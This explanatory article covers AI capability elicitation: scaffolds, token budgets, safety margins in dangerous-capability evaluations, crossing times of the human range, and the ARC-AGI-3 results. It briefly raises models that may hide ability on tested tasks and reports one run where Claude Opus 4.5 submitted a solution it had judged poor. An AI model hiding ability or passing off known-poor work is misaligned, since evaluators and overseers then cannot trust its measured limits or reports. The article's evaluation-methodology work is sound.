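| Calculator, search and other tools | Translation | About 1 (no gain) |
| Calculator, search and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 |
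| Chain of thought | Grade-school mathematics | About 9 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | MATH | 1,700 |
| The same fine-tuning, with majority voting | MATH | 1,200,000 |

Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates implausibly high. Their main finding, a CEG above 5 for most methods, is easier to believe. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a CEG of 5 was equivalent to about one year of growth in compute, and a CEG of 20 to about two years.

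CEG measures gains that researchers have already found, so it is evidence about past overhangs but not directly about what remains. Combining past gains is also risky. If they multiplied, chain of thought (9) and a rating model (26) would together give a CEG of 234, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish and had too little data to check. The measure also doesn't suit most agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. A bare model can't browse the web however much training compute it gets, so C′ doesn't exist. Eli and Joel try to predict future gains in these units in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but warn that their work contains a lot of guesswork.

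### What more effort has bought

A more direct way to estimate overhang is to put more work into elicitation and measure how much the score changes. METR (2024) did this with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple game and answering questions by searching the web. It compared the effects of OpenAI's post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and METR's own scaffolding.

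| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Basic, with a worked example | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

METR's best scaffold added tools for browsing and editing files. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose one. These changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Post-training added 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold.

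A test of the raw model would have understated GPT-4's score by 26 points, but that gap is not purely elicitation, since post-training can also teach new skills. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The 8-point gain is weak evidence that the overhang is small. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

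METR also ran two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold. An evaluator who had tried only those two might have mistaken the scaffolds' faults for the model's limits.

Two years later, critics suspected that METR was underestimating newer models by not using the scaffolds that AI companies sell to programmers. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by comparing the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and the simpler ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Triframe has copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them.

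To measure the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial scaffolds did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Companies designed these scaffolds for programmers who check in and correct the model, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. The study is good evidence against a large gain from switching between existing scaffolds on such tasks, but it can't rule out a gain from a scaffold built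 for unattended work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found larger effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the best outside scaffold on SWE-bench. The outside scaffold's advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, the test had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

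AISI also spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cybersecurity tasks. Better tools, instructions and planning raised one leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the unoptimised one used. AISI says in one place that it measured the gain on its development tasks, and in another that it tuned the scaffold on a separate set. If it measured the gain on the tasks it had tuned for, the improvement on new tasks would probably be smaller.

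### Buying more attempts and longer runs

A test can also stop a model before it has finished. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could complete the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

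The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, in the same research, models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software tasks, raising the token budget from one million to ten million increased success by about 25%.

Part of the overhang is easier to forecast because evaluators can plot scores against token budgets and extend the curve. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same amount. AISI saw no plateau, so evaluators can use the curve to estimate the next gain but not where performance will level off. They also can't use it to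 predict a new scaffolding idea, which might raise the whole curve.

Gains from longer runs fall between the two meanings of overhang, because people know that a longer run may help but can't tell how much until someone pays for one.

### The dispute over large hidden gains

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether existing models had a large overhang of undiscovered abilities. Those who thought so pointed to GPT-3, most of whose known abilities were discovered after its release. Companies were putting far more effort into their next models than into studying the ones they had. Several more years of work on prompting, scaffolds, fine-tuning and the study of models' internal workings would presumably reveal more abilities, as earlier work had. By the time a test showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, the model might already be well past that level.

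Sceptics replied that reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily reached ability, so the overhang had probably been stable or shrinking since GPT-4. They asked for an example of a useful task that current models failed but could do with a better general scaffold. In their experience, models failed on unfamiliar code because they reasoned too shallowly. METR's modest gain from scaffolding also suggested that waiting six months for a better model would achieve more than building elaborate scaffolds for an old one.

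The other side answered that being unable to name a future discovery is poor evidence that there won't be one. That's fair, since few people could have described reasoning models in 2020. But the same reply would apply to a model with no overhang, so it can't show that the overhang is large.

Several participants took a middle position, thinking that models might be badly under-elicited on messy work, such as running a small shop or using a graphical web browser, because developers had put less training and engineering into it than into programming. One proposed setting a rough bound by measuring how well the model does on the kinds of task its developer trained it for, then assuming that better elicitation could bring messy work up to that level. This is a sensible precaution, but the bound would be too low if the model is also hiding ability on the trained tasks.

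The evidence up to 2026 supports each side on different tasks. In programming, the sceptics were largely right about recent models. METR found no gain from Claude Code or Codex, and Liu and Han found that switching scaffolds changed outcomes no more than repeating a run. But on SWE-bench in 2024, waiting for a new model would have been the worse choice. AISI reports that, historically, even the strongest new models in a minimal scaffold had failed to match the previous generation's best agent.

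Elsewhere, the gains were much larger than the sceptics generally expected. Different scaffolds and tools made a large difference to Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA, as did better memory to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a surprising result in 2026. But these methods were fairly ordinary, which suggests poor testing more than deeply hidden ability. Developers also kept releasing better models. In 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

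Whether waiting for a better model beats scaffolding the current one matters mainly to someone deciding how to spend money. The answer doesn't settle how dangerous an existing model could become. A better successor doesn't reduce the risk from a model whose weights have been published, because nobody can recall the copies and anyone can keep trying new methods on them for years.

### Allowing for later elicitation in safety decisions

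A developer can allow for overhang by acting before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. If T is the dangerous score and m the safety margin, the model passes only if

best measured score + m < T.

The margin has to cover any further ability people might elicit before the next test. METR suggests such a margin in its example evaluation protocol because the developer may improve the model between tests, and outsiders may too, especially if they steal the weights.

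Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, built in a margin by setting its warning threshold low. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest.

A low bar works well when better elicitation would make occasional successes common, but not when the test's scaffold makes success impossible. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 first scored 0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game, so no bar above zero would have warned of what it could do there.

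Some evaluators now ask what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends matching the test to the attacker's skill, knowledge and computing power. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that developers are also moving from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could elicit from it in a given time. This gives evaluators specific limits on resources and time to test within, and makes the margin a forecast that later events can prove wrong.

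Goemans and colleagues go on to argue that rules centred on models will miss a growing share of the risk. They divide what they call non-model gains into three kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing on each answer. With one new method, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
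- **Asset gain** comes from resources the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch research papers, software sites and leaderboards for new methods, then retest models already in use. Companies that build much more capable systems on someone else's model would share the duty to test them. Cloud providers might look for suspicious surges in computing, although the researchers doubt that this would be practical or lawful. They also want society to prepare for failures, for example by having DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

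One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do, so the model remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models should stay, but reply that cheap gains let more people reach dangerous abilities even if the most advanced systems improve no faster. The reply is convincing for open models, which attackers can enhance without the developer's knowledge. The case for asset gain is weaker. To show that it could be large, they cite Davidson's work for improvements worth 1,000 times the training compute, but Davidson and colleagues distrusted estimates of that size. Most of the paper's authors also work at Google DeepMind, and the proposal would move some responsibility from model developers to other companies.

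Retesting is the most useful of these ideas because it deals with overhang directly and needs no new institution. A new scaffold would trigger a new test of every model still in use, including those that passed the year before.

The clearest evidence that a margin is too small is that someone later gets the same model to beat its original score by more than the margin, using resources an attacker could plausibly have. The gain from AISI's two weeks of work was nearly twice a 5-point margin, so that margin would have been too small if the gain carried over to new tasks. Evaluators can also find warning signs before anyone beats their score. If the score is still rising when they run out of time or tokens, they have not found the ceiling. If their methods can't recover an ability that researchers have deliberately locked behind a password, they may also miss real hidden abilities.

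Margins can also go out of date. AISI found that larger budgets reveal faster progress between models as well as higher scores, so a margin based on how much older models gained may be too small for new ones. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, as the newest did on AISI's longest narrow cybersecurity tasks, evaluators need harder tasks to measure how much more it can do and set a margin.

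## Using crossing speed as a measure of progress

How long a safety margin lasts depends partly on how fast AI moves through the human range, which crossing time measures. AI took decades to get from beginner to champion in chess. On MedQA, it took 11 months, going by publication dates, to get from the pass mark to the expert reference score. Progress may well have sped up, but these two figures alone aren't enough to show that, because they cover different distances and different kinds of change.

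### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts (2020) published five case studies of how long AI took to cross the human range, or a large part of it.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
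| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Some of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from an unsourced graph. The end date depends on the measure. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 and Kasparov's was 2851. Ending with the 1997 match would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

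The evidence for draughts comes mostly from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) warns of discrepancies in it. In the 1994 match, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title only because Tinsley fell ill and withdrew. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) bases the start of the crossing on conversations with people who write programs for the original 1998 game, and the end on a 5–0 win at its sequel, StarCraft II.

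The short crossing in image classification depends on a very small human sample. The task is to name the object in a picture in five guesses or fewer. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried it and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The neural network AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%, but was still behind the best of the five. The upper baseline, 94.9%, is the score of the better of two people who had practised.

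Almost every advance in these records came from a new program, a newly trained network or a faster computer, rather than from new methods applied to an unchanged system. The chess ratings in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, for example, are for each year's top program on that year's hardware, starting with a machine rated 1631 in 1984.

StarCraft comes closest to an exception, because the result depended on the interface between the game and DeepMind's program, AlphaStar. Critics complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). A stricter limit on AlphaStar's commands might therefore have moved the end of the crossing to a later year.

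### Why decades and months are hard to compare

The chess crossing runs from beginner to champion, whereas both MedQA baselines describe people with medical training. A better comparison for the MedQA crossing would be the last part of an older crossing, such as StarCraft. According to Game Developer, StarCraft programs were still far below professionals when DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in 2016. AlphaStar beat a professional in December 2018. That last part took about two years, which an average over 20 years doesn't show.

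The starting conditions differ too. Chess programmers began with machines that could barely play. A general model may first be tested on a new task after years of training on other things, so the measured crossing time excludes those years. Test designers also tend to choose tasks just beyond current models, where a fast crossing is more likely than on a random task.

Many fields have no usable starting date. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a comparison of people and programs in five areas, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Without a beginner's score, nobody can say when such a program entered the human range.

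Older crossing times served as evidence about how wide the human range is. *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* cites the slow progress in chess and Go as evidence against the idea that AI would pass very quickly from weak to brilliant human performance. Recent fast crossings don't settle how wide the range is, because they could mean that progress has sped up, that the newer tests span a narrower part of the range, or that someone found a better way to use an existing model.

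### Splitting a gain between model and method

The last possibility can be separated out if researchers have the right scores. Suppose people replace model M₁ and method E₁ with model M₂ and method E₂. The change in score is

S(M₂, E₂) − S(M₁, E₁) = [S(M₂, E₁) − S(M₁, E₁)] + [S(M₂, E₂) − S(M₂, E₁)].

The first bracket is the gain from the new model under the old method, and the second is the gain from the new method on the new model. Changing the method first is equally valid and gives a different split.

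In the *Chain of Code* tests on BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47% with answer-only prompts and 73% with chain of thought. GPT-4 scored 69% and 88%. The total gain from switching both the model and the prompt is 41 points, whichever changes first.

| Order of change | Credited to the model | Credited to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 69 − 47 = 22 | 88 − 69 = 19 |
| Method first | 88 − 73 = 15 | 73 − 47 = 26 |

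Chain of thought added 7 fewer points for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so whichever change is counted first gets credit for those 7 points. Averaging the two orders credits 18.5 points to the model and 22.5 to the method. The average is convenient but no more correct than either order.

Credit for the crossing is even harder to divide between prompting and better models. The average human rater scored 68%. Chain of thought took GPT-3.5 Turbo past that score, while GPT-4 roughly reached it without chain of thought. Either change could have produced the crossing, so the credit depends on which one researchers tried first.

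### The ARC-AGI-3 series

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when leading models scored below 1%. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The early figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The dates from July onwards come from ARC Prize's results list, and the Standard scores for October and November come from Faisal.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Best listed score |
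|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May (analysis published) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 1 May (analysis published) | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
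| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the Standard score rose by 55 points in 55 days. Comparing Sol's Standard score with Astra's best score gives a rise of 92 points over the same period, which overstates the speed under a constant scaffold by about two thirds. After September, progress shows up mainly in the leading Standard score, which gained another 18.5 points by November, because the best score had almost no room left to rise.

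Even the Standard series did not keep the prompt and reasoning settings constant. When ARC Prize announced Opus 4.8's result in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it also changed the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. That could matter a lot, since removing a similar invitation lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 26.8 points in Lencevicius's four-game experiment. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, whereas GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is the best of six settings. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, though "high" may mean different things at different companies.

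The scoring rule also makes progress look more sudden. It squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, so a model that takes three times as many actions as the baseline on every level scores 11%. ARC Prize also found that once leading models understand a game, they usually play about as efficiently as people. Scores can therefore stay near zero while models gain partial understanding. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out within six steps how to rotate a container and pour paint, but it never combined the two and scored 0%.

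The choice of scaffold changes the crossing date for some human baselines more than others.

| Human baseline | Standard scaffold | Best listed scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Average tester, about 48% | 2 September, GPT-6 Astra | 2 September, GPT-6 Astra |
| Median finisher, 100% | Not reached by 17 November | 2 September, GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% rounds up to the official baseline, and at maximum effort it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median finisher. With the Standard scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 came closest but fell almost 19 points short, so whether models have crossed this baseline depends on the scaffold. The date for passing the average tester is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 48% estimate of that tester's score comes from the public games. If the average tester would score below 30% on the semi-private games, Opus 5 passed that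 baseline in July.

A scaffold outside the official test gives an earlier crossing date on the public games. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reported on 25 August that GPT-5.6 had scored 100%. Agno, the company that published the work, also lists a "cold" run of GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, just above Agno's human baseline of 95.4%. The crossing under that scaffold happened between the model's release on 9 July and the August report. Gemini 3.7 Flash also beat Agno's baseline, but it used manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing the games, so its gain from the "method" includes another model's knowledge of the test.

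In the official scores, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter scored 90.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol without it. If the model is changed first, the decomposition attributes 54.9 points to the model and 35.9 to the Provider Adapter. Changing the method first requires a semi-private score for Sol with the Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize's list does not include. On the public games, OpenAI's two memory settings added 25 points to Sol's score. If they added the same on the semi-private games, the new model would account for about 66 points and the method for 25. The new model was probably the larger cause in either order.

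On a nearly saturated test, splitting progress between the model and the scaffold can be almost meaningless. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added 7.6 points with the Standard scaffold but only 0.1 with the better scaffold, where the score rose from 99.9% to 100%.

### Whether to hold the scaffold constant

On one view, elicitation is noise that a measure of progress should remove. ARC Prize built the Standard scaffold on this principle. TNW likewise criticised OpenAI for declaring a new era based on a score of 99.9% when the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher score as evidence that the model had saturated the test.

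According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that every benchmark measures the technical setup along with the model. People use whole systems, so an improvement in memory that lets them complete new work is real progress for them, whether it comes from the model's weights or the program around the model.

Keeping the scaffold constant can also bias the comparison. If a developer trains a new model to make better use of retained reasoning, testing it with an old scaffold that discards that reasoning will understate how much the model improved.

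ARC Prize now takes a third approach, reporting both scores, which is the best of the three. A constant scaffold is better for comparing models, and the best permitted scaffold is better for judging what people can do with them. To measure progress, someone also has to run the older models in the newer scaffold. Otherwise, the best scores will jump when the scaffold arrives, and readers will credit the jump to the next model.

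### Trends across many tests

Broader measures of progress have the same problem. On the three measures where Epoch AI found faster progress, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. New weights and a new built-in method therefore arrived together, and the trend cannot separate their effects.

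The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests, as a possible reason, that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

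Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks with the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%.

The formula has no term for the elicitation method, so a gain from a better scaffold appears as a gain in the model's ability. On a benchmark with α_b = 1, raising a score from 50% to 73% corresponds to one extra unit of ability, or almost two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. The distortion is usually smaller because they include only models with results on at least four benchmarks, which limits the influence of one unusual score.

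Ho and colleagues also looked for an acceleration in the combined scores. In their best fit, the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below their chosen threshold of 2. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The result is a reason to investigate further but is weak evidence by itself.

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, which uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in about 11 months, compared with about 19 months at METR's earlier rate of one doubling every 196 days.

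A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, gave the same pace, compared with about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet. However, METR had to extend its test because most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

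The METR trend probably depends less on the choice of scaffold than the ARC-AGI-3 series does, because METR found no clear gain from switching to Claude Code or Codex.

### Ability has no natural scale

Claiming that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement. On the Celsius scale, for example, a rise of one degree is the same amount anywhere on the thermometer. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no such scale. A test can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers convert answers into numbers.

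Lewis found that each rise of about six percentage points in a model's raw score on the METR tasks corresponds to one doubling of its time horizon. Progress that looks steady when plotted as scores therefore looks explosive when plotted as hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured ability directly, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

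Lewis offers another explanation for the acceleration in 2024. Newer benchmarks tend to distinguish more sharply between models, so the same improvement in ability produces a larger rise in score. METR's test changes similarly at the point where very short software tasks give way to longer ones. If this explanation is right, METR and Epoch AI may have detected the same measurement flaw instead of confirming each other's results. Lewis concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive, and it does not rule out a real acceleration.

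This objection does not affect crossing dates or the time between two crossings on the same test. A crossing requires only that the AI score be higher than the human score, and rescaling cannot change which score is higher if it preserves their order. But the scale matters when comparing crossing speeds in different fields, because nobody knows whether the step from a medical pass mark to an expert score is larger than the step from a club chess player to a master.

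The decomposition also depends on the scale. Measured in percentage points, the model's share of the 41-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard was 54% in one order and 37% in the other. Log-odds is a common alternative that gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the shares were 44% and 47%, so much of the disagreement between the two orders came from using percentage points.

### What crossing speed can predict

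Crossing speed is most useful for planning around similar tests under similar conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, the leading Standard score went from below 10% to above the average tester's estimated level in about eight weeks. ARC Prize expects to release a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, but a model reached the top of this one in just over five months. Anyone planning to prepare a harder test or a safety measure once AI reaches beginner level should expect to have months to do it, and should probably start earlier.

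Fast progress on one test is much weaker evidence of progress in other abilities. Claude Opus 5 raised Anthropic's ARC-AGI-3 score from 1.5% to 30.2%, but it gained far less on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the benchmark, thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, while Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that it does not rule out broader gains in reasoning. R&D World notes that GPT-6 Astra, despite its near-perfect score, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general measure of intelligence, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

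Past speed is also a poor guide to when the next elicitation method will appear. A trend measured with a constant scaffold can roughly forecast the scores of the next few models, if scores are not yet near the test's maximum. But a new scaffold can arrive between releases and raise the scores of several existing models at once. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, but that advantage disappeared on the day ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results.
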